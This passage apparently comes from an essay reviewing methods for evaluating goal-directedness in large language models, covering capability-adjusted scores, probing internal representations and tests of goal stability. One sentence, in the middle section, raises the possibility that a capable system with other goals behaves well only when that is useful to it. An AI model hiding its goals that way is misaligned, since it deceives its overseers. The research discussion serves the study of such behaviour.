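A system can score low on a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these by comparing how well an agent does with how well it could have done if it had used its abilities fully. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest possible tower, but it can still get the top goal-directedness score of 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows. An agent that does no better than chance gets 0.

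This is an improvement for systems that fail through lack of skill, which Powers's test would have missed, but it doesn't help when success is impossible. Even if the alchemist made full use of his abilities, he would get no closer to the philosopher's stone than someone mixing chemicals at random, so there would be no difference to measure.

Another approach is to look for the goal inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that as an AI system becomes more capable, success alone becomes weaker evidence of its goals, because a system with other goals might behave well when that is useful to it. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside will work. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another program couldn't tell from a network's internal settings which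 task it had learned. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in such networks. But these networks only sorted points into two groups, so it is doubtful that they had goals. A different way of reading their settings might also have identified the task.

Some researchers now test whether a goal is stable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess AI agents, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores how well a system keeps to its goal when its instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert it. This is a kind of persistence, but the disturbance acts on the goal rather than the route to it. The result can be hard to interpret. An assistant that drops one task as soon as its user asks for another may have no stable goal, or its goal may have been to do what the user asked all along.
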